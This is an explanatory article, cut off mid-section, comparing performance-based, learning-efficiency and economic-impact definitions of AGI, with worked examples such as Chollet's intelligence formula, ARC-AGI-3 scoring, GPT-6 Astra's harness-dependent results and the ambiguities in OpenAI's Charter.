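# Impact-based definitions of AGI and transformative AI compared with learning-efficiency definitions

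## Three ways to define advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability, at roughly the human level or above. Researchers, companies and forecasters agree on roughly that definition but disagree over what a system would have to do to qualify, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, a nonprofit that promotes AGI research, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

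Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001, while Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it as about 2002. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and had asked friends for a less controversial title than their working one, "Real AI". Their book described AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems its builders had not anticipated.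 The two earliest descriptions therefore already differ, since Gubrud's emphasizes usefulness while Goertzel and Pennachin's emphasizes learning.

According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Goertzel also wanted the term "AGI" to unite a small community of researchers and to contrast with "narrow" AI such as chess programs. Business leaders later adopted the term, and its meaning shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, that many people now use it for what researchers used to call superintelligence. He thinks the first large language models were already AGI because they were general, even though they did many things badly.

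### Performance, learning and impact

Most definitions of advanced AI are based on performance, learning efficiency or impact. A performance definition is based on how well a system does a range of tasks, regardless of how it came to do them. An efficiency definition is based on how little prior knowledge and experience the system needs to acquire a new skill. The best-known example is the measure that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. An impact definition is based on the work AI can take over, the money it can make, or the economic or social change it brings about.

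*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, 2026) instead sorts definitions by what each one counts as an achievement. It identifies five families, plus a position that counts nothing as an achievement. Three of the five families (outperforming people at tasks, advancing through capability levels, and matching a human profile on psychological tests) are performance definitions in the sense used here.

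A hypothetical system, Clerk, shows how far the answers can diverge. Clerk can do 85% of the tasks in a typical office at least as well as the median person paid to do them. Using it costs $300 for work that a person would do for $50. It needs 5,000 practice games to play an unfamiliar board game as well as an adult does after 20. Two years after its release, a few law firms use it overnight, and it has had no detectable effect on the national accounts of any country.

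Clerk is AGI under a performance definition that requires median skill on most office tasks, but not under an efficiency definition, because it needs 250 times as much practice as a person. Impact definitions give different answers depending on whether they require a system to be able to do most office work, to do it at a price people would pay for ordinary jobs, or to have already had a large effect. Clerk meets only the first requirement. If its price fell to $30, it would also meet the second, even though its abilities would be unchanged.

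Real systems are lopsided too, sometimes in the other direction. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The AGI Society reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, though its score depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI reported that the same model scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of practical computing tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results suggest that GPT-6 Astra, unlike Clerk, is better at learning unfamiliar tasks than at practical work, but the comparison is loose because percentages on different tests share no common scale.

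Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote in a 2026 essay that the choice of definition matters more than it used to because AI's abilities turned out to be "jagged", far above people's in some areas and below them in others. Years may therefore separate the dates on which different definitions are met. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, one system might have met them all at about the same time. Aguilera Briones tested the popular claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the loosest family of performance definitions. The result under economic definitions was inconclusive because evidence that AI was replacing workers was lacking. He did all the scoring himself, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would score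 the same way.

### The parts of a definition

Applying a definition requires specifying five things: the quantity it measures, the human comparison group, the threshold, the date of the comparison and the judge. Most published definitions don't specify all of them. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out "which humans, at which tasks, under what conditions of access and effort".

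It is easy to mistake which quantity a definition is based on, because the same term can refer to different ones. "Human-level", for example, can describe the quality of a system's output or the speed of its learning. The result also depends on whether you count tasks or jobs. Clerk does 85% of office tasks, but if every office job includes at least one of the remaining tasks, it can't fully take over any job.

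The comparison group could be anyone from the median adult to the best specialist alive. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that the definitions from Microsoft and OpenAI would fit the best human at each task, a random human or an average over everybody. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes much further. It argues that "human-level" is only a "sociological comparison", because human abilities vary with schooling, culture and tools, and there is no agreed way to add them up. This doesn't seem to justify giving up on human yardsticks. A stated sample of people doing stated tasks is a usable yardstick, as long as nobody applies the result to other tasks.

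Thresholds usually contain two numbers, the level of performance required on each task and the number of tasks on which the system must reach it. Definitions containing the word "most" tend to leave both numbers unspecified.

An impact-based definition depends on which year's jobs it counts. If the standard is that AI can do 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, the target is fixed, and Aguilera Briones reports that forecasting and risk work often uses a 2025 baseline of this kind. If the standard uses the current year's jobs, the target moves, because people leave work that machines have made cheap and take up work that machines cannot yet do. Performance definitions have a similar problem. A person taking a test in 2026 may be using a chatbot, and whoever sets the test must decide whether that counts as human performance.

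The remaining question is who judges whether a system meets the definition. A company can certify its own system, an outside auditor can certify it, or the definition can be explicit enough for any reader to apply. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, dismissed self-certification in a podcast interview in February 2025, calling a company's claim to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as quoted by Victor Tangermann in *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*. A financial interest in the verdict makes a definition a worse public standard, much as a safety rule is suspect when the firm it binds wrote it, but it does not make the definition wrong.

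### Two performance definitions

Two proposals show how much of this list a careful performance definition can fill in. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", rates systems on generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance starts at "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) and then follows percentiles of skilled adults: "Competent" from the 50th, "Expert" from the 90th, "Exceptional" from the 99th, and "Superhuman" for a system that beats everyone. A general system gets the grade it reaches on most cognitive tasks. As of September 2023, the paper graded ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, although they were already Competent at short essays and simple code.

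For English writing, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the 50th percentile is a higher bar than the median of humanity. The researchers don't specify how many tasks a system must handle. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they describe what a good benchmark would contain without providing one. Rival definitions can be placed on the same scale. Agüera y Arcas's view that early language models were AGI corresponds to Emerging, and OpenAI's threshold corresponds to Exceptional, three levels higher.

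*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more concrete. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Ten abilities drawn from the theory, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each count for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

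The group acknowledges that the total can hide a zero like this one. A system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything from one day to the next, so the group advises people to report the whole profile of abilities along with the total. The group also chose to weight the abilities equally, and different weights would have given GPT-5 a different score. Anyone may grade a system from the published task descriptions, and readers can decide whether they trust the grader.

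Burnell and colleagues have since developed the profile idea further, without a total score. They propose ten faculties of their own, a private set of test tasks and an independent audit, and they would plot each system's results against those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Their plan is a protocol with hypothetical profiles, so it has no scores yet to compare with the 57%.

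All three groups include learning among the abilities they want to test, but this does not make their proposals efficiency definitions. A model that learns nothing new would lose a tenth of the marks or a little more under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, compared with nearly all of them under an efficiency definition.

### Potential and realised effect

A system's potential effect is what it could bring about if people used it widely, and its realised effect is what it has brought about so far. After the price cut, Clerk has a large potential effect but hardly any realised effect yet.

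Morris and colleagues make this distinction in "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", one of their six principles for defining AGI. They argue that a system that demonstrably can do the required tasks is AGI whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a definition could require that AI be able to replace some share of workers without requiring that it has already done so, which would take deployment. They want to keep deployment out of the definition because factors outside the system, including laws, ethical worries and public resistance, can keep a capable system from being used.

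The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that outperforming people at most paid work is a fact about the state of the world, so testing for it in a laboratory is a category error. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. They add that no simulation reproduces the mess of a real workplace, so nobody can be sure that AI could do the work until firms have tried it nearly everywhere. On their view, people can recognise AGI only in retrospect.

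The medical example shows that permission limits what AI does. Morris and colleagues would accept this, since it is their reason for leaving deployment out of their definition. The practical difficulty of verifying potential effects is harder to answer. Claims about potential effects concern conditions that do not yet exist, and the evidence for them weakens as the test becomes less like the job. Realised effects are easier to verify, but they arrive late and reflect everything else that happened in the meantime as well as the system's merits.

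Impact definitions therefore range from potential to realised impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists examples from the completion of economic tasks to measurable effects on whole economies. OpenAI's Charter is near the potential end because it describes systems that outperform people at most "economically valuable work". Read literally, this is close to a performance definition in which tasks count according to what people pay for them. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. This test requires an actual hiring decision, but only from one employer. Nadella's alternative to self-declared milestones, "the world growing at 10 percent", is at the realised end. Transformative AI, meaning AI that causes change on the scale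 of the industrial revolution, also belongs there, though forecasters apply the term to systems that do not exist yet as well.

### Shifting goalposts

People who argue about AGI often accuse each other of shifting the goalposts, which here means changing the standard once a system nears or meets it. Raising the standard and lowering it both count, and either can be done honestly. Musser recalls that when programs beat people at chess and Go, the field redrew the line between human and machine to exclude the machines, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it.

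Aguilera Briones distinguishes refining a definition from shifting it. A refinement is recorded, keeps old results interpretable and applies only to later systems. Changing the threshold after the results are known is a shift, no matter who does it. This rule is strict enough to count some sensible revisions as shifts. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation. Language models now pass some versions of it, and Morris and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable as a criterion for AGI. Under the rule, that is a shift. But their reason, that the test mostly shows how easily people are fooled, goes back to a chatbot from 1966, long before language models passed.

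## Defining AGI by learning efficiency

François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire one. A chess program can beat every grandmaster because it has played millions of games or because programmers wrote a lot of chess knowledge into it, but neither would help it learn bridge. Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) expresses this definition as a formula.

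### Chollet's formula

The formula draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system $IS$ is

$$I_{IS,\,scope}=\underset{T\in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\cdot\frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T}+E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

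$T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks included in the average. A system's intelligence is therefore defined only relative to a stated scope, and "human-level" has to mean human-level over the range of things people can learn. The skill threshold, $\theta_T$, is the performance that counts as having learned the task, and the weight, $\omega_T$, reflects how much the person applying the formula values that task. $C$ is a curriculum, a course of practice that brings the system to the threshold, and $P_C$ is its probability.

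The fraction is the part of the formula that concerns learning. Generalization difficulty, $GD$, is the share of the solution that practice does not reveal. More exactly, it is the proportion of the shortest program reaching the threshold that you would still have to specify if you already had the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. If the practice covers everything in the exam, $GD$ is zero, and passing adds nothing to the system's intelligence score. Priors, $P_{IS,T}$, are the share of the solution present in the system before it starts. Experience, $E_{IS,T,C}$, is the relevant information available from practice that the system does not yet have, summed over every step and divided by the length of the solution.

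As an example, two hypothetical systems, Quick and Slow, learn the same new board game to the same standard. The shortest program that plays the game well enough is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2. Ten practice games reveal 400 bits that the systems didn't start with. The games don't reveal the other 600 bits of the program, so the generalization difficulty is 0.6. For simplicity, the threshold, the weight and the probability are all 1.

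Quick absorbs all the information in the ten games the first time through, so its experience is 400/1,000, or 0.4, and its score is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1.0. Slow absorbs only 40 bits each time through, so it has to play the same ten games ten times. The first round contains 400 bits that it lacks, the second 360, and so on down to 40 in the last, for a total of 2,200. Slow's experience is therefore 2.2, and its score is 0.6/(0.2 + 2.2) = 0.25. An ordinary test of playing strength would rank the two equal. The formula scores Quick four times higher rather than ten, partly because information stops counting once Slow has absorbed it.

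Priors are in the denominator because otherwise a developer could write the entire solution into a program and present it as a learner that needs no practice.

### Why a test has to stand in for the formula

Nobody can calculate this number for a real system. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given result. Even a rough estimate for nursing would require writing out what a good nurse does as a program, then working out how much of that program was already present in a neural network, which stores its knowledge in billions of unlabeled numbers. Chollet accepts that people can use only a "computable approximation" and that quantifying priors is impractical.

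His solution is to make priors and experience roughly equal for all test-takers and compare their results. The tasks should draw only on "core knowledge", which is what people know from birth or learn very early, such as that objects persist and can block each other. Every test-taker should get the same few examples. If a person and a machine start with the same relevant knowledge, any remaining difference in their results reflects how well they learn.

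That condition matters a great deal for current systems. Chollet warns against using such a test on a system with more prior knowledge than a person, and large language models learn from more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. For these models, the comparison is fair only to the extent that their training text doesn't help them solve the test's puzzles.

### Can developers buy skill?

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, runs the best-known tests of this kind. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* contrasts this with the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, which it calls a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience. A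 developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at one task after another, which hides how poorly the system copes with anything new.

This seems right as a point about measuring intelligence. Two systems might translate English into French equally well, even though one learned from billions of paired sentences and the other can pick up a language from a grammar and a few hundred pages of text. A French test can't distinguish them, but the difference matters for predicting how well each would handle a language with few records.

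But a customer who pays for a French contract gets the same contract from either system, and the victim of an AI-run fraud loses the same amount whether the system learned the trick from ten examples or ten million. Chollet concedes much of this, since he accepts that relying on extensive training data or built-in knowledge is fair when the task itself is the goal. The objection therefore applies to people who treat economic usefulness as a measure of intelligence, but not to those who define AGI by economic usefulness because they want to know about jobs or harm.

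The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), comes close to making the same concession. It argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and an exact way of checking answers, and it expects AI agents to transform software engineering and "eventually most of the economy". It still considers those models short of AGI because their reasoning remains tied to the fields they trained on. ARC Prize's account therefore implies that AI could change most of the economy without being AGI.

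Learning efficiency still matters to customers indirectly. According to the technical paper, collecting knowledge of a field and building automatic checkers are expensive, so companies will do them first where they are profitable. Companies may have to pay again when the work changes. In some cases they can't buy enough examples because too few exist, as with repairs to a machine of which there are only twelve, or a disease in its first week. How efficiently AI learns will therefore affect which work it takes over and how soon.

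A system that could learn as fast as a bright ten-year-old but, like the child, couldn't do any job on its first day is also an awkward case. The shorter form of ARC Prize's definition, "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans", would seem to count it as AGI. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which examines Chollet's proposal through a dialogue, takes a more cautious position that I think fits this case better.

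One of its speakers doubts that intelligence, in the everyday sense, is just efficiency at acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. Twenty-five are public, 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are for a competition. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to learn by trial and error what counts as winning and what the keys do.

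The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, so that only core knowledge would help. They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it unaided.

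The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game compared with people. Moves spent exploring count as well as moves spent carrying out a plan. For a level that people complete in $h$ moves and the AI completes in $a$ moves, the score under ARC Prize's current rules is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose the human figure is 24 moves. An AI that takes 30 moves scores (24/30)², or 64%. One that takes 48 scores 25%, instead of the 50% a plain ratio would give. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize systems that try moves haphazardly until something works. An AI that finishes in 20 moves would get 144%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total. No game can score above 100%.

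The human baseline has changed since the launch. The first version of the technical paper, from March 2026, used the second-best person on each level and capped the score at 100%. ARC Prize switched to the median person and a 115% cap on April 14, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), and the revised technical paper also uses the median. ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it made the changes because an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach in at least one level, and because one poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent run.

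ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point, but leading models were scoring below 1% at the time. The choice matters much more for a system near the human level. If the second-best person in the example had needed 18 moves, the AI that took 30 would have scored 36% under the old rule instead of 64%. The new cap also means that an AI can score 100% without matching the median person on every level, contrary to ARC Prize's statement. An AI that earns 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game can take about 20% more moves than the median on the last level and still score 100%.

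The "median person" is also the median only among people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says "Humans score 100%", which is true in the sense that at least one person solved each game. But in ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

momom2, a forum commenter who read the technical paper, estimated from its graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%, and accused ARC Prize of choosing its metrics to make people look good and AI look bad. The complaint about the slogan is fair. The commenter's further claim that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of matching the best human is too strong, since an AI that takes one and a half times the median number of moves still gets 44%.

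### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for the model under two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses histories that would otherwise be too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings.

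| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9% score and said in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to match real-world use and did not specifically target the test. The same table listed 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the two scores do not show how much the model itself improved. Constantin also noted that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter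 scored 34 points higher than Astra at full effort in the Standard harness.

Constantin's title overstates the evidence, though. The adapter contains no information about the games. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, while the Standard harness removes the model's earlier thinking and leaves it with a notebook, so the adapter is arguably closer to how the human players played. It also differs from the game-specific harnesses that ARC Prize objected to in March. One of those, from Duke University, raised an earlier model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, whereas Astra with the adapter did well on nearly the whole semi-private set.

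The Standard score still reveals a weakness, since a model that has to choose its own notes evidently often chooses badly. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In March it said its official leaderboard would report scores obtained without a harness, and it now reports both results, labeled separately.

The result on moves surprised ARC Prize more. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even on games they could solve. Instead, leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then use about as many moves as a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent called SARBLOH, which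 cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, typically with 0.77 times the human number of moves. That ratio excludes the 40 levels it failed, which were presumably the hardest for it to understand.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation still declined to call the model AGI, explaining that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It added that it had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

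ARC Prize had been less guarded on an earlier page, *ARC-AGI-3*, where it said that people could declare the arrival of AGI once an artificial system matched "the learning efficiency of humans". The two positions are compatible if the system must match that efficiency across everything a person can learn, as the longer definition requires, because 55 grid games are a small sample of that. Before Astra took the test, ARC Prize had already limited what it could prove, so the refusal doesn't look like a change of standard in response to the result.

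The definition is incomplete because ARC Prize has not specified a result that would establish that a system is AGI. Nobody can compute its formula, and a system can pass its test without being AGI. The technical paper describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", with new tests to follow as AI improves. The designers will likely run out of tasks that people learn more efficiently than AI does, but concluding that AI had reached AGI would then be a judgment based on their failure to find such tasks, not on a defined threshold.

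The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims made for language models, agreed that the result was impressive but not proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the result also does not establish whether Astra meets OpenAI's own standard for AGI, which concerns economic work.

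### Which resource should count

A claim about efficiency means little unless it specifies the resource. Chollet's formula uses information, but he mentioned computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of moves as a proxy for all of them. According to the technical paper, counting moves allows a direct comparison between brains and computers, penalizes blind trial and error, and reflects risk, since each move in a dangerous place is a chance to get hurt.

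The number of moves is a reasonable measure of experience, because each move gives the player a new observation. It is a poor measure of computation, because the rules do not count reasoning, calls to other software or anything else that leaves the game unchanged. SARBLOH writes search programs in Python and then plays a whole sequence of moves, so it may examine a vast number of possibilities that are not included in its move count. People also think before they move, but they can't do searches like that in their heads.

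Comparing costs gives a different ranking. Astra's run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. If they completed private games as often as public ones, that is roughly $35 per completed game, so Astra cost about ten times as much. On the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, AI had been cheaper than people. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task, while people received $5 a task plus a fee for showing up. Prices matter to anyone deciding whether to use a system, but they can change without any change in how well it learns. Astra's best adapter run cost over a quarter less than its best Standard run.

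ARC Prize estimated that a human brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, and suggested that this is a closer comparison with AI than the players' pay. But OpenAI's price for Astra has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as power, so comparing it with the brain's electricity exaggerates the difference. A fair comparison would need the amount of electricity Astra used, which ARC Prize did not report.

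Training data is the hardest resource to account for, and the one closest to the original worry that developers can raise a system's skill just by training it on more data. Chollet's formula measures how much of the solution the system already contains after training, which it treats as priors, rather than the number of words or games the system trained on. ARC-AGI-3 has no term for priors and relies on the novelty of its games to make them equal across test-takers.

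The technical paper reports that in tests on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard code for colors in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code or told it which test it was taking. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training included a lot of ARC material. It believes that training on similar puzzles, deliberate or not, had inflated scores on the first two tests, because a developer can generate and solve millions of them for training until hardly anything in the real test is new to the model. This is harder with ARC-AGI-3, whose private games differ more from the public ones. OpenAI's assurance that it had not targeted the test covered the harness settings, not the training data. If Astra had practiced on thousands of similar games, its low move counts would partly reflect that practice, and Chollet's formula would give it less credit than the score does.

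## Defining AGI by economically valuable work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's conversation test with an "employment test" based on paid work, which ARC Prize rejects as a measure of intelligence. To pass, he wrote in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would have measured progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so software without a body could not pass.

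*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ranks the employment test as more demanding than two others. One requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the other to enroll at a university, take classes as students do and earn a degree. The ranking makes sense, since a degree prepares a student for a few occupations and Nilsson's test covers all occupations. His fraction still needs a rule for weighting occupations, because one with two million workers could count the same as one with two thousand, or a thousand times as much.

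### Eleven words in OpenAI's Charter

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter contains no test for AGI and doesn't specify who decides whether a system qualifies, so whether the promise applies depends on how someone interprets the definition.

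"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, but it leaves unclear how much human help a system can need and still qualify. Suppose a lawyer works out what the client wants and collects the files, an AI drafts an excellent contract in four minutes, and the lawyer then spends two hours checking it. The AI drafts autonomously but depends on the lawyer for the rest of the work. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous. Separate systems for law, accounting and design could jointly satisfy the definition, although "general" suggests a single system that can do all three.

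Matching people should not count as "outperforming" them, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether outperforming means doing better on quality, speed or cost. Most businesses would consider a system better than a bookkeeper if it did equally good work at a hundredth of the price, even though the two would be tied on quality.

Which "humans" AI should be compared with depends on the purpose. Typical workers are the better comparison for predicting what employers will do, because employers would usually hire them otherwise, but predicting whether AI will make discoveries that people have missed requires comparing it with leading specialists. The gap between typical workers and leading specialists is small in some occupations and very large in others, such as mathematics or surgery.

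"Economically valuable work" is work that people do for pay. It includes childcare by a nanny but not by a parent. It also includes nursing, building and driving, so under a literal reading, a system confined to a computer could qualify as AGI only if most paid work took place on computers. The Charter doesn't specify which year's work counts, so the standard may change as paid work changes.

The definition concerns potential effect, so it doesn't require anyone to lose a job. Job losses could also come without AGI. A publisher might replace its translators with software that translates worse but costs almost nothing. Even if thousands of firms made similar choices, the software would not have outperformed the people it replaced in quality. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", which would make no sense if that impact were the criterion.

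### "Most" in a town of 25 workers

The word "most" is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because the share of work at which an AI outperforms people depends on the unit used to measure work. In a hypothetical town, 25 people work 40 hours a week each. Together they do ten kinds of task, and an AI outperforms them at six.

| Kind of task | Does AI outperform people? | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages |
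|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | Yes | 40 | $25 | $1,000 |
| Bookkeeping | Yes | 60 | $30 | $1,800 |
| Translation | Yes | 20 | $40 | $800 |
| Programming | Yes | 80 | $60 | $4,800 |
| Contract review | Yes | 40 | $80 | $3,200 |
| Market research | Yes | 60 | $40 | $2,400 |
| Managing and negotiating | No | 100 | $60 | $6,000 |
| Nursing | No | 250 | $40 | $10,000 |
| Building and repair | No | 200 | $35 | $7,000 |
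| Cooking and cleaning | No | 150 | $20 | $3,000 |
| Total | 6 of 10 | 1,000 | | $40,000 |

The AI outperforms people at 60% of the tasks, which counts as "most". But those tasks take up 300 of the 1,000 hours (30%) and account for $14,000 of the $40,000 in wages (35%), so the AI falls well short of "most" by either of those measures. Counting whole jobs gives the lowest figure, as it did for Clerk. If ten office workers share the first seven kinds of task equally, the AI can't take over any of the 25 jobs.

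Another defect of counting tasks is that the result depends on how someone divides work into tasks. If the town's statistician split nursing into five tasks, such as giving medicines and dressing wounds, the AI's share would drop from six in ten to six in fourteen, or 43%, although neither the AI nor the town had changed. The shares of hours and wages would stay at 30% and 35%, which is a good reason to prefer those measures. Wages are closer to the phrase "economically valuable", but they count an hour of contract review as four hours of cleaning. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft sets its threshold in profit, which differs from all three measures.

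Whether physical work counts matters even more than the choice of unit. Without nursing, building, and cooking and cleaning, the AI outperforms people at six of the seven remaining tasks, and its share rises to 75% of hours and 70% of wages. People who disagree about how close AI is to the Charter's threshold may agree about every ability in the table and disagree only about whether to include those three rows.

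Cost and the choice of comparison group change the figures in the opposite direction. If the AI cost $50 for each hour of human work it replaced, it would be cheaper than people only at programming and contract review, which make up 12% of hours and 20% of wages. If it beat the typical worker at all six tasks but the best specialists only at bookkeeping and translation, comparing it with the specialists would reduce its share to 8% of hours.

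### GDPval: experts judge the work

OpenAI has since tried to measure the ability that its Charter describes. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as computer-based if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. The 44 chosen occupations include compliance officers, film editors and real estate brokers, and the people in all 44 together earn about $3 trillion a year.

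Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a possible client. The manager gets the client's request and a price list, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

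For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. A single comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes included its own name. Pairs of graders agreed on 71% of comparisons.

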